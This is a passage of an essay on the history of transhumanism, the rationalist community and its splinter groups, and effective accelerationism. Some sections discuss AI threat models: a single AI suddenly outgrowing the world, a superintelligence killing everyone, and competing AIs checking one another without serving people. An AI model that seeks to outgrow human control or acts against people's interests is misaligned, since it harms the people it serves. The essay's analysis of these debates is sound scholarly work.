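Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He thought that people who tried to solve safety without a concrete design for an AGI would miss important things. He also thought that solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so the careful project would probably not be first. Another reader replied that there was no point in being first to build a machine that might destroy everything, and laboratories still have much the same argument.

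Most of this history comes from what Yudkowsky recalled about six years later. He admits he is unsure of the order of events, and says that people who were there have already corrected him once. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, by Yudkowsky and Ruby, dates the last step to 2003. But the posts from 1996 and 2001 show where he started and that he went through a stage of favouring both safety and speed, so the broad outline seems reliable.

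### Libertarians and social democrats

Most Extropians wanted as little government as possible. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* recommends ten basic books, including Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues for a society without a state. More told McClellan that private ownership of the air and oceans would reduce pollution because polluters would have to pay the owners.

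Goertzel liked the technology but not the politics. In the mid-1990s he suggested on the list that compassion might be a universal ethical principle and that not every human relationship was economic. He got some abuse and some Rand-style refutations, and then everyone went back to their earlier discussion. He let his thirty-day free trial of the list run out without taking a paid subscription. In his 2000 essay he called for "a humanist transhumanism" that would care about people too poor to buy the new technology.

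Bostrom and Pearce had by then founded the World Transhumanist Association, which welcomed people of any politics. The sociologist James Hughes, who became its executive director, was its best-known social democrat. In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he argued that governments should make enhancement technologies safe and give everyone access to them. He and the Extropians disagreed about what transhumanism was for. But libertarians had been involved in the association from the start, since More, Morrow and Vita-More all helped to draft its declaration in 1998.

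### More's answer to precaution

The precautionary principle is, roughly, that people should hold back from something that might do serious harm, even without proof that it will. Max More thought this disastrous because it leaves out the harm people suffer while they wait. His proactionary principle would weigh the harm from restricting a technology as well as the harm from using it, and would put the burden of proof on those who want the restriction. Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* summarizes the proactionary principle as pressing ahead and trusting people to deal with new problems as they come up.

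The Extropy Institute aimed the proactionary principle mostly at outsiders. In 2004 it held an online summit to respond to the precautionary principle and to *Beyond Therapy*, according to the programme kept by Humanity+. *Beyond Therapy* was a report by President George W. Bush's bioethics council that was wary of using medicine to enhance healthy people. When the institute closed two years later, it named the proactionary principle in its closing letter as the idea with the most to offer in future. Followers of e/acc now claim the Extropians as ancestors, and the principle is probably their best evidence for that claim.

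It also conflicted with what Yudkowsky had come to believe. He refused to proceed until he knew it was safe, which is a stricter form of precaution than most environmentalists would ask for. More's principle works well for technologies whose problems appear gradually and can be fixed, but Yudkowsky thought that the first serious mistake with a superintelligence would leave nobody to fix anything. The disagreement is mainly about whether such mistakes are recoverable. A general attitude to technology does not settle that, so someone could reasonably follow More on gene therapy and Yudkowsky on AI.

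### De Garis's forecast of war

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on building artificial brains, expected a far more violent division. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he forecast a war between "Cosmists", who would want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who would try to stop them because the machines might exterminate humanity. He expected the war to come in the second half of the 21st century and kill billions of people.

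It is too early to say that de Garis was wrong about the war. He was right that whether to build superintelligent machines would become a major political question, which few people outside these circles expected in 2005. His division of people into two sides holds up less well. Verdon fits fairly well as a Cosmist, since he does not much mind whether humans or machines inherit the universe. But most accelerationists say they want AI because it will help people, and much of the safety-focused camp would like to build superintelligence once somebody knows how to control it. The scheme also has no good place for Yudkowsky, who in 2001 wanted a godlike machine that was safe, or for laboratory leaders who build the machines while calling for a slower pace.

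### Whether anyone split off

The four tests from the previous section give the following results for the three divisions among transhumanists and for More's campaign against precaution.

| Division | One body before? | Did members leave together? | Rival organisation? | Did both claim the original purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians and singularitarians | Yes | No | A new institute, but not a rival | No, the new list chose a narrower one |
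| Haste and safety among singularitarians | Yes | No | No | Yes, in that both sought the singularity |
| Libertarian and social-democratic transhumanists | Only loosely | No | Partly, with shared members | Yes |
| More and the advocates of precaution | No | No | Yes | No |

None of these disagreements was a schism. The dispute with advocates of precaution was closer to a conflict between a movement and a counter-movement, since the bioethicists on a presidential council, for example, had never been Extropians.

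The singularitarians look like a friendly spin-off, a specialism that people could take up while remaining Extropians. The charter's remarks about bad posts were unflattering to the parent list, but Yudkowsky kept posting there. In September 2000, when he was already signing himself as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute, he wrote on the Extropian list that he had no authority over other singularitarians. He announced his work on Friendly AI there the following spring, and in July 2001 he was arguing there about the meaning of "singularity". His principles also called being a singularitarian "a personal, not a communal, decision".

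His change of mind is harder for the identity explanation to account for. The explanation predicts that some of his disappointed supporters would leave together, but no breakaway institute appeared. Goertzel, who kept trying to build AGI, even served for a time as the Singularity Institute's director of research.

One reason there was no split may be that the change came in stages, and that Yudkowsky presented each stage as a better way to reach the same goal. The organisational explanation also fits, because there was hardly anything to fight over. The Extropy Institute was short of money, and the Singularity Institute in its early years was mostly one researcher and his funder. But so few people were involved that the lack of a split is only modest evidence for either theory.

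The separate transhumanist organisations eventually more or less reunited. History News Network's *Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006) reported that the institute was "declaring 'victory'". The World Transhumanist Association outlasted the institute, changed its name to Humanity+, and now keeps the programmes of the Extropian conferences on its website.

### The same people in 2026

On 9 January 2026, More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online to debate AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) described the debate as a revival of the old list, with the same people discussing the same subjects. The article openly supports the transhumanist side and often attributes arguments to "other participants" without naming them.

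All four still took seriously the possibility that people might build superintelligence, and both sides based their arguments on the danger of extinction. Max More said that everyone now alive is dying of ageing and that AGI could help to prevent it. Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, because nobody understands how current models work inside. He now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. The others answered that present models may only be tools for building a more transparent successor, and that several imperfect safeguards together could be good enough. Yudkowsky disagrees because, as he argued in 2008, a single failure would be enough to cause disaster.

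They disagreed most about what governments should do. The man who had put a minus sign beside regulation in 2001 now proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that defied it. He would count the policy as a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. Others preferred to build defences as threats appear, such as vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against harmful AI, an approach close to More's proactionary principle.

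Mindplex presents the debate as one between "doomers" and transhumanists, which would put Yudkowsky outside the movement he grew up in. Vita-More was gentler, telling the others "We're not aligned" while saying that they were all good people and had known each other for decades.

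## How the rationalist community formed and who left it

In November 2006, the year the Extropy Institute closed, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky became the main contributors to *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about the predictable mistakes people make in reasoning. By then Yudkowsky had stopped trying to hasten superintelligence and begun to worry about it, and he thought few people reasoned well enough to see the danger. He posted almost daily for about two years. In March 2009 he started LessWrong, where readers could publish their own essays. According to the EA Forum, he reused his old posts as its first content. Members call these posts the Sequences because he arranged them in series to be read in order.

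### A group wary of groups

The psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out social identity theory in 1979. A person's social identity is the part of their self-image that comes from the groups they belong to, along with the feelings attached to belonging. Because people like to think well of themselves, they want their groups to compare well with others.

It takes very little to make people favour their own group. In experiments published in 1971, Tajfel and his colleagues randomly divided schoolboys in Bristol into groups, but told them the grouping was based on whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then divided small sums of money between other boys, knowing only which group they were in. Most favoured their own group, and many accepted a smaller total for it to widen its lead over the other.

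In 2007 Yudkowsky advised readers to avoid political examples, because politics makes people argue like soldiers, and warned that any group with a cause will drift towards becoming a cult unless its members keep resisting. But in LessWrong's first month he complained about the opposite problem in *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, which recalled a fundraising appeal in which donors kept quiet while people who had decided not to give explained their reasons to the whole mailing list. He asked readers to say so when they agreed, because a group whose members voice only objections will lose to groups whose members readily voice support.

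The community soon developed a strong identity anyway, and its distrust of loyalty was part of it. Members could take pride in being harder to sway than other people. They also shared the Sequences and a large private vocabulary drawn from them. Local groups began holding meetups, and from 2012 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops on reasoning techniques.

In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan (2025) describes the first rationalist group house, Benton House, which was meant to recruit talented young people. One resident, Mike Blume, arrived depressed and unemployed, and got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to charity. According to Brennan, Yudkowsky had little to do with the houses or the organising, and spent time with people who disagreed with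 him.

About 1,600 readers answered LessWrong's 2013 survey. Roughly nine in ten were men, and the average age was about 27. Asked what was most likely to kill most of humanity this century, only about one in seven chose AI, which was the founder's main fear. More chose an engineered pandemic.

### The 2008 debate on sudden takeoff

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on *Overcoming Bias* about whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky expected I. J. Good's intelligence explosion to take place inside one project, which might go from unimpressive to unstoppable in weeks or even hours. He relied heavily on the example of human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and evolution had little time to redesign them, but humans can do vastly more.

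Hanson preferred to reason from economic history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster at the first transition and 67 times faster at the second. If another transition of similar size came, the doubling time would fall from 15 years, or about 780 weeks, to

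780 ÷ 250 ≈ 3 weeks at the fast end, and 780 ÷ 67 ≈ 12 weeks at the slow end.

Hanson expected this enormous change to happen across the whole economy. In earlier transitions, no single group had left everyone else behind, because people copied inventions and traded. His example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who planned in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build still better tools. The tools were brilliant, but they spread through the economy and his laboratory never became dominant. Yudkowsky answered that the tools had not improved the brains of the people using them, so the cycle of self-improvement was incomplete.

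The dispute came from a disagreement about method. Hanson trusted ideas that had already worked on many known cases, while Yudkowsky thought growth statistics held no precedent for a mind that could rewrite itself. They debated again in person in 2011 and still did not agree. Their continued disagreement was a little embarrassing in a community that admired Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem, which proves that two perfect reasoners cannot go on disagreeing if they start from the same assumptions and each knows what the other has concluded.

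The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson has lasted, but it did not split the community. Yudkowsky left the blog about three months after the main exchange, and many readers followed him to LessWrong. But LessWrong had a different purpose, which was to let anyone post, and the two sites did not compete for members. In 2013 Yudkowsky's institute published the debate as a book, including Hanson's objections in full.

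Hanson was an economics professor with his own salary. He neither worked for Yudkowsky's institute nor controlled its money, and nobody was trying to make him do anything. The debate did not threaten the group's identity either, because members saw arguing about hard questions as the group's purpose. The organisational and identity explanations both predict no split here, so the case does not help to choose between them. The intelligence explosion was also still a forecast in 2008. The same disagreement would have been harder to tolerate if the two men had been running a laboratory and had to decide whether to switch a machine on.

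### Evaporative cooling

The community has its own theory of how groups become extreme. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2007) considered why some groups seem to grow more fervent after a shock, such as a failed prophecy or a scandal about the founder. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which people who have given up a great deal for a belief defend it harder because they cannot bear to have been wrong. Yudkowsky suggested that a group can become more fervent even if none of its members do.

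The term "evaporative cooling" comes from physics. Physicists can cool a cloud of trapped atoms by letting the fastest ones escape, because those that remain are slower on average. In a group, the members with the most doubts leave first, and average commitment rises. Suppose ten members have commitment scores of 1 through 10, with an average of 5.5. If the two least committed members leave, the average rises to 6.5, even though none of the remaining eight has become more committed.

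More generally, if a fraction *f* of the members leaves,

change in average = *f* ÷ (1 − *f*) × (old average − leavers' average).

In the example, *f* is 0.2 and the leavers' average is 1.5, so the group's average rises by 0.25 × (5.5 − 1.5) = 1. The average falls if the most committed people leave. It would have dropped to 4.5 if the members with scores of 9 and 10 had left instead.

The doubters were also the people most likely to argue with the zealots, so once they leave, the remaining members hear fewer objections and may themselves become more extreme. Yudkowsky therefore recommended tolerating awkward members well past the point where throwing them out seems justified. The political theorist Russell Hardin had earlier proposed much the same mechanism.

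To test the theory, researchers would have to measure the same people's commitment before and after a shock. If the leavers had scored lower than the stayers, and the stayers' scores had not changed, departures alone would explain the rise in the group's average. If the stayers' scores rose at once, before the departures could have changed what people heard, dissonance would be the better explanation. A slower rise would be hard to interpret, because the second half of the theory also predicts it. If the leavers had been as committed as everyone else, the theory would be wrong about that group. LessWrong's surveys cannot settle this, because they are anonymous snapshots of whoever chose to answer. Evidence about particular groups of leavers does give some hints.

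### Neoreactionaries and post-rationalists

Neoreactionaries are bloggers who reject democracy and equality. The best known, Curtis Yarvin, wrote as Mencius Moldbug and commented on *Overcoming Bias* in its early years. In 2013 several LessWrong users, including a former media director of the Singularity Institute, started a neoreactionary blog called *More Right*. Yudkowsky publicly denied that the blog was an offshoot of LessWrong. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had become one of LessWrong's most popular writers, published a long rebuttal of neoreactionary ideas on his own blog.

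Reactionaries were always a small minority. In the 2013 survey, between 2 and 3 per cent of respondents described their politics as reactionary. Even if all of them had left, the community's average political position would hardly have changed. On a scale from 1 (far left) to 10 (far right), if the average member scored 4 and the reactionaries were 2.4 per cent of members and all scored 10, their departure would have moved the average about 0.15 of a point to the left.

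Neoreactionaries affected the community's reputation far more than their numbers would suggest. In the *New Yorker* in 2020, Gideon Lewis-Kraus argued that rationalists saw their willingness to discuss objectionable ideas calmly, often with monstrous people, as part of their identity. This makes it awkward for them to expel anyone for an opinion. The two groups seem to have separated mostly because neoreactionaries found readers elsewhere and rationalists disowned them. *More Right* had few members to take with it.

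Post-rationalists left even less formally. They are former rationalists who came to see the community as dogmatic and neglectful of the parts of life that cannot be measured. Many gathered on Twitter, where they called themselves "TPOT", for "this part of Twitter". Some people who never really left also call themselves post-rationalists, to show that they do not accept all of the community's ideas. The group formed no new organisation and had no agreed date of leaving, so its departure was a drift, as one would expect from Hirschman's argument about easy exit.

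If evaporative cooling is right, LessWrong should have become more orthodox after the post-rationalists left, but the effect is hard to see because so many of the most committed writers drifted away at about the same time. According to the EA Forum, around 2013 Yudkowsky turned mainly to fan fiction and Alexander launched his own blog. By 2016 the organisers of the community's survey were calling it a "diaspora" survey, and about 3,000 people answered it, roughly twice as many as in 2013. The community had spread across many sites without dividing into camps. LessWrong went quiet until a new team rebuilt it in 2017 and 2018.

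### Leverage Research

Leverage Research was an independent research organisation close to the rationalists, founded in 2011 by the philosopher Geoff Anders. Its researchers worked on Connection Theory, a general theory of psychology. They drew diagrams of how a person's goals and beliefs fitted together, and practised "belief reporting", which meant resolving to tell the truth and then stating what one "really" believed. Brennan points out that someone briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them, take the report as a discovery, and end the relationship.

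When Connection Theory failed to explain everything, some researchers turned to bodywork and began to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. According to Brennan, many gradually came to believe in the occult more literally, until the organisation broke up into factions that fought one another with rituals.

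Evaporative cooling explains little of this, because Leverage disliked firing people. It moved researchers who were unhappy or harming others to other internal groups instead. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, keeping them should have moderated the organisation, but the groups kept their research secret even from each other, so the sensible groups had no way to check the strange ones.

Leverage had its own founder and theory from the start, so it was not a breakaway from the rationalist community either. The wider community gradually shunned it. Members had to defend or apologise for their employer at rationalist parties, so they went to fewer of them and became more isolated. The break-up inside Leverage was closer to a schism, though the factions Brennan describes seem to have been quarrelling groups of colleagues. It is not clear that any of them left together to found a lasting rival.

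### The people called Zizians

"Zizians" is a name for a few people around the blogger Ziz LaSota, who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to take part in the rationalist and effective altruist movements. An anonymous critic within the rationalist community invented the name. The people it describes do not use it, and they deny having a clear leader or even being a group. Most are transgender or non-binary, and most are vegan anarchists. Some of them believe that the two halves of a person's brain can have different genders and conflicting interests.

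LaSota came to think that CFAR and Yudkowsky's institute had betrayed their own ethics. She and her associates accused both organisations of discriminating against transgender women, misusing donations and leaving animals out of their plans for AI. Staff who were worried by her ideas and behaviour stopped inviting her to CFAR events. In 2019 police arrested her and three others at a protest outside a CFAR retreat. The protesters said CFAR employees had falsely told police that the group was armed.

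Investigators have linked the group to six deaths. News reports up to November 2026 record no verdict in any of the killings, and none of the charges reported against LaSota are for those killings.

| Date and place | Who died | State of the case in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, Vallejo, California | Emma Borhanian, an associate of LaSota. The landlord Curtis Lind shot her; he said that tenants had attacked and stabbed him | Prosecutors charged two of the alleged attackers with her murder, on the theory that the attack led to the shooting. Trial due in January 2027 |
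| December 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Prosecutors charged their daughter with first-degree murder in June 2026 |
| January 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind, who was due to testify about the 2022 attack | Prosecutors charged a data scientist with murder, alleging that he meant to silence a witness |
| January 2025, Coventry, Vermont | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, in a shootout at a traffic stop | Bauckholt's companion pleaded not guilty to charges over Maland's death. Federal prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty |

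Ramer reported the Pennsylvania charges, the newest in the table, on 24 June 2026 in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*. LaSota has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge in Maryland of having guns and ammunition while a fugitive from justice. In March 2026 the judge agreed to have her competence to stand trial assessed, and in November Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she would represent herself.

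Brennan treats the group's involvement in the violence as established and blames it on a belief about decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Yudkowsky had proposed a theory in which people choose as if setting a policy that others can predict. For example, nobody has a reason to blackmail a person known never to give in. According to Brennan, the Zizians concluded that one should always escalate when threatened. This does not follow from the theory, because refusing to pay a blackmailer is very different from attacking one. A policy of escalation also deters only people who know about it, and a landlord or a border agent has no reason to know.

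The claim that this belief caused any of the deaths is still a theory about people who have not been tried, and Brennan admits that any account of the group's inner workings is speculative. The best evidence that ideas mattered is that the man charged with murdering Lind seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If he is guilty, pressure from LaSota is an unlikely explanation, though he could have had other motives or been influenced by other associates.

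The Zizians come closer to a sect than anyone else who left, since they claimed to take rationalist and effective altruist ethics more seriously than the institutions did. They had no budget or board seat to protect, and they left after failing to get a hearing, as the identity explanation predicts. But there were only a handful of them, and they built no formal organisation.

Their departure also doesn't fit evaporative cooling, in which the moderates leave, because they were among the most zealous members. When the most zealous members leave, the parent group becomes more moderate, while the splinter starts out extreme and has nobody to restrain it. Cooling could still have happened later, inside the splinter. One of the four protesters, who was never linked to the killings, says they broke off contact with the others in 2022, before the attack on Lind. The theory would predict such a departure,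 but the evidence for it is one person's account.

### Why small demanding groups formed

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs around the rationalist community, some of them harmless. Besides Leverage and the Zizians, the article covers Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp whose leader is accused of abuse by former members. The article draws on interviews with ten people associated with such groups and others who knew the early community. Brennan is also a rationalist, and some of the interviewees were Brennan's friends or former partners. This presumably made them franker, but it may also have made it harder for Brennan to judge them.

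The explanation starts with the Sequences, which seem to promise an art of thinking that can solve readers' problems and admit them to the small elite shaping humanity's future. The promise appeals most to people with serious problems. When they find that the real community is ordinary people with a few useful techniques, some look for somebody who can keep the promise. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians, said that rationalists distrust mainstream experts but often do not think for themselves either: "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

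Rationalists also admire people who follow an idea to its conclusions and act on it, even if that means breaking rules. This helped them worry early about COVID-19 and AI. The habit is dangerous when the idea is wrong, and more dangerous when someone else has done the reasoning. The expected stakes of AI add to the pressure to act. A person who believes that humanity may soon die out, but who lacks the skills to help prevent it, may join any project that offers them a role or spend years trying to fix their own mind first.

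All of this applied to Benton House as well, which turned out fine. Brennan argues that the difference was how people spent their days. Residents of Benton House learned to drive, found programming jobs and played games. Members of the groups that went wrong spent up to ten hours at a time on tense conversations about psychology and each other's motives, including what it meant that somebody had eaten the last chip. Even within Leverage, a team working on a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal. Running a program shows whether it works, but nothing outside the group can show that a theory about a housemate's hidden motives is wrong.

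This is plausible, though the causation may partly run the other way, since a group already in trouble has more to talk about. Isolation made it worse. At Black Lotus, when a follower objected to something the leader had done, the leader consulted several others. If three of them thought he was wrong and one thought he was right, he sent the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector.

The economist Laurence Iannaccone offered a different explanation of demanding groups in *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994). He wanted to explain why churches that impose odd rules about dress, diet or friendship often do better than relaxed ones. He argued that people produce worship together, so each member's enjoyment depends on how much the others contribute. A church that demands nothing fills up with people who sing half-heartedly and leave the work to others. Strict rules keep those people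 out. They also limit members' outside activities, so members put more time into the church. Beyond some point, the rules' burden outweighs their benefits and even keen members leave.

The arithmetic is the same as in evaporative cooling. If each person's benefit depends on average commitment, then after the two least committed members leave, the group is worth 6.5 to each of the eight who remain, up from 5.5. But a strict group filters people continuously through its rules, without needing a shock.

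Leverage fits this fairly well. It provided work, housing, meals, friendship and therapy, so people who relied on it for all of these had a lot to lose by leaving. Iannaccone's theory also implies that strict groups appeal most to people with few good alternatives, and Brennan found that many members were mentally ill, out of work or cut off by their families. But the theory is better at explaining why people join and work hard than why some groups end in misery. Benton House was also demanding, but it did not end that way. One interviewee told Brennan that after Black Lotus, learning to trust other people again took a long time, which is hard to reconcile with Iannaccone's model, in which members stay because they are better off.

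One of Brennan's interviewees doubted that there was anything special to explain. Abuse, bad workplaces and even murder happen everywhere, the interviewee argued, and the rationalist cases may simply get more attention because they involve unusual philosophy. The interviewee could well be right, since nobody has counted how many such groups form among, say, an equal number of Bay Area yoga students or start-up employees.

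The objection has some support, depending on whom one counts. If the half-dozen groups had 30 members each, they would have involved 180 people, which is 6 per cent of the 3,000 who answered the 2016 survey and a smaller share of all readers, most of whom never answer surveys. The share must have been considerably higher among people who moved to the Bay Area to live and work with other rationalists. The 2023 and 2024 surveys drew only a few hundred responses each, so they are little help in estimating how large either group is now. People who only read LessWrong at home have little reason to worry about any of this, but Brennan's advice to keep work, housing and therapy separate seems sensible for someone moving to Berkeley, whichever theory is correct.

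## Effective accelerationism and whether it is a schism

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) seems to have begun outside the rationalist community. In May 2022 four writers calling themselves Beff Jezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle launched it in an online newsletter, and Jezos announced it on Twitter as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that some readers liked e/acc, some thought it was mad, and several asked what it was. Jezos later admitted the announcement was partly a joke.

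Few people outside Twitter noticed e/acc until 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a safety-focused charity, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. e/acc's founders thought it strange and dispiriting that technologists were warning the public about their own work. Their message also appealed to many technologists who did not work on AI, after years of the public blaming the technology industry for problems as varied as high rents and the 2016 election. In an informal Twitter poll, e/acc's followers split about evenly between left and right.

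On 16 October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen posted his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on his firm's website. It has about 5,200 words in 15 parts, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* (Jones, 2023) reported its vision of 50 billion people settling other planets. Andreessen named Beff Jezos as one of the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Few people knew that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon until *Forbes* named him that December, according to Fortune (2023). Verdon confirmed it and continued to use both names.

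### The main argument

The fullest statement of the doctrine is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points from July 2022 by Verdon and a colleague. Its main argument has five steps:

1. Physics favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turn it into waste heat.
2. Life is one such arrangement. Intelligence makes life better at finding energy, and a market is a kind of intelligence that makes a whole civilisation better at it.
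3. People should side with what physics favours, which the *Notes* call the "will of the universe".
4. Civilisations adapt through variety and competition, and regulation suppresses both.
5. People should therefore speed up technology, above all AI, and let markets decide how to use it.

Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use all the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. The philosopher Toby Ord, a co-founder of EA, puts humanity's present use at about 12 trillion watts, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the planet offers. If energy use grew at 2 per cent a year, humanity would reach the first level in about 465 years, or in about 97 years at 10 per cent.

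### What the physics shows

The first step comes from Jeremy England, a physicist who studies how matter behaves when something outside it keeps supplying energy. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong, works through his derivation. It starts from a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999:

probability of a process ÷ probability of its exact reverse = exp(entropy released into the surroundings)

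A 170-gram cue ball rolling at 2 metres a second has 0.34 joules of kinetic energy, which friction turns into heat in the table as the ball stops. Dividing this energy by the temperature times Boltzmann's constant gives the increase in entropy, about 8 × 10¹⁹. The chance that the table's atoms will push the ball back the way it came is therefore about 1 in exp(8 × 10¹⁹), too small for it ever to happen in practice.

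England extended this to compare two states that a system might end up in, A and B. In words, his equation is

log(probability of A ÷ probability of B) = how much closer A is to equilibrium + how much more easily A reverts + how much more energy A dissipates on average − how much more A's dissipation varies from one path to another.

Only the third term supports e/acc. It implies that, other things being equal, the system is more likely to end up in the state that has absorbed more work from outside and released it as heat. But other things are rarely equal, and the first two terms often favour lifeless matter.

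The essay finds no mistake in the derivation but disputes Verdon's use of it. England's equation applies to systems that are driven by an outside force and can shed heat into their surroundings, such as a Petri dish being shaken in a warm bath, or the Earth under the Sun. As far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe supplies it with energy, so the equation does not apply to the universe as a whole and cannot show what the universe favours.

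Even where the equation applies, it seldom predicts life. A patch of bare soil turns sunlight into heat about as well as a patch with a tree on it. Mercury has 0.38 times the Earth's radius, so it presents about 0.14 times the area to the Sun, but each square metre gets between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight. In total, Mercury receives and dissipates roughly as much energy as the Earth does, yet it has no life. The difference lies in chemistry and temperature, which researchers would still have to study in detail.

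Counting entropy leads to the even odder conclusion that, if people ought to maximise it, they should throw everything they own into black holes. Throwing a stock of nutrients into any realistic black hole produces far more entropy than letting bacteria grow on it.

Verdon has a partial answer to this. The *Notes* describe turning free energy into "utility" at larger and larger scales, and a black hole isn't useful to anyone. But utility is not a quantity in physics, so someone has to decide what counts as useful, and England's equation doesn't help with that decision.

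### From what is favoured to what is good

Even if physics did favour large, energy-hungry civilisations, it would not follow that people should help to build them. One reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Many infants also once died of natural causes, and people were right to try to prevent those deaths.

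The LessWrong essay adds that someone who falls out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. If the tendency towards bigger civilisations were as strong as gravity, nobody would need to campaign for it. An accelerationist can reply that the direction is fixed but the speed is not, and the *Notes* do mention helping the process along. That removes the contradiction, but the accelerationist then needs a separate argument that faster is better.

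Verdon also has ordinary moral reasons that don't depend on thermodynamics. He said in an interview that EA and e/acc "align on quite a few things" and that both care about civilisation and the benefit of all.

### Variety, regulation and competition

The *Notes* rely for the fourth step on a theorem by R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and genetics. Under this theorem, natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the inherited variance in fitness. Companies can stand in for organisms. If half of an economy consists of firms growing at 2 per cent a year and the other half of firms growing at 8 per cent, the average is 5 per cent and the variance is 0.03² = 0.0009. The average growth rate then begins to rise by 0.09 percentage points a year as the faster firms take over. If the two halves grew at 0 and 10 per cent, the variance would be 0.0025 and the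 rise 0.25 points, and if every firm grew at 5 per cent, both would be zero.

Variety speeds up selection, at least among things that copy themselves reliably in a stable environment. But Fisher's theorem does not explain where new varieties come from, and "fitness" in it means only the tendency to multiply. The theorem also does not show that regulation reduces variety, and some regulation, such as breaking up a monopoly, increases it. The most serious problem with applying the argument to AI is that selection works only if other variants survive when one fails. If one laboratory in a hundred built a machine that killed everyone, the other ninety-nine could not learn from the mistake.

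The *Notes* make a better case against central control when they leave out biology. They argue that regulators see only part of what is going on, that information degrades on its way up to them, and that they use models simple enough to put into words to steer a far more complicated economy. If the people at the top are corrupt or wrong, the whole system goes wrong with them. This is close to the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning, and it is a good reason to doubt that officials could plan the development of AI. It is less persuasive against simple prohibitions such as the ban on leaded petrol, which did not require governments to model the whole economy.

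*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that e/acc's faith in markets is more worrying than its faith in technology, and objects to managing 21st-century technology with an 18th-century economic system. The system's age proves little by itself, and the harder question is whether competition would restrain a dangerous AI or help produce one.

Accelerationists want many competing AIs, with their designs open to everyone, so that a thousand good ones could deal with a bad one. Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, compares this to the gun lobby's claim that a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with one. This approach could work if AI improves gradually across the whole economy, as Hanson expected in 2008, but it would fail if one system pulled far ahead within days, as Yudkowsky feared. It also assumes that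 the thousand AIs would act in people's interests, when they might keep one another in check without doing so.

The founders deny that they oppose safety work. Bayeslord called alignment research valuable "reliability engineering" and complained about people who said e/acc was against it. But Verdon puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero", and someone who believes that has little reason to give up much for safety.

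### Whether people are part of the plan

The *Notes* declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life, and present this as a break with transhumanism. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist. He thinks minds will have to leave biological bodies to reach the stars, and compares attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth was the centre of everything. He points out that humans would not exist if every earlier species had been able to prevent its successors.

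Torres replies that most transhumanists have no such allegiance either. Ord writes that keeping humanity forever as it is might squander its potential, and Bostrom has written that permanently losing any chance to transform human nature could be an existential catastrophe. Torres is right, as far as the material goes. Many Extropians hoped to have their minds copied into computers.

The main difference is over who has to survive. Someone who signs up for cryonics wants to be revived personally, in whatever body is available. Verdon's goal would be met if intelligence spread through the galaxy without any humans, altered or otherwise. He argues that humans had predecessors too, but most of those predecessors are extinct, so his argument offers little comfort to someone who hopes to be revived.

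Verdon does want the successors to be conscious, and he and a colleague call the loss of all consciousness in the universe "the absolute worst outcome". The *Notes* say there is no need to worry about this, because unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. They offer no evidence beyond the suggestion that consciousness appears once a mind is large and complex enough. Consciousness may well have been useful to animals, but that does not show that intelligence requires it. If Verdon is wrong, his programme could lead to the loss of all consciousness.

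Many people who used the label did not want to be replaced. In his manifesto, Andreessen imagines 50 billion people settling space and promises them falling prices and abundance. So e/acc contained two quite different hopes, and its followers could put the label in their profiles without choosing between them.

### The debt to Nick Land

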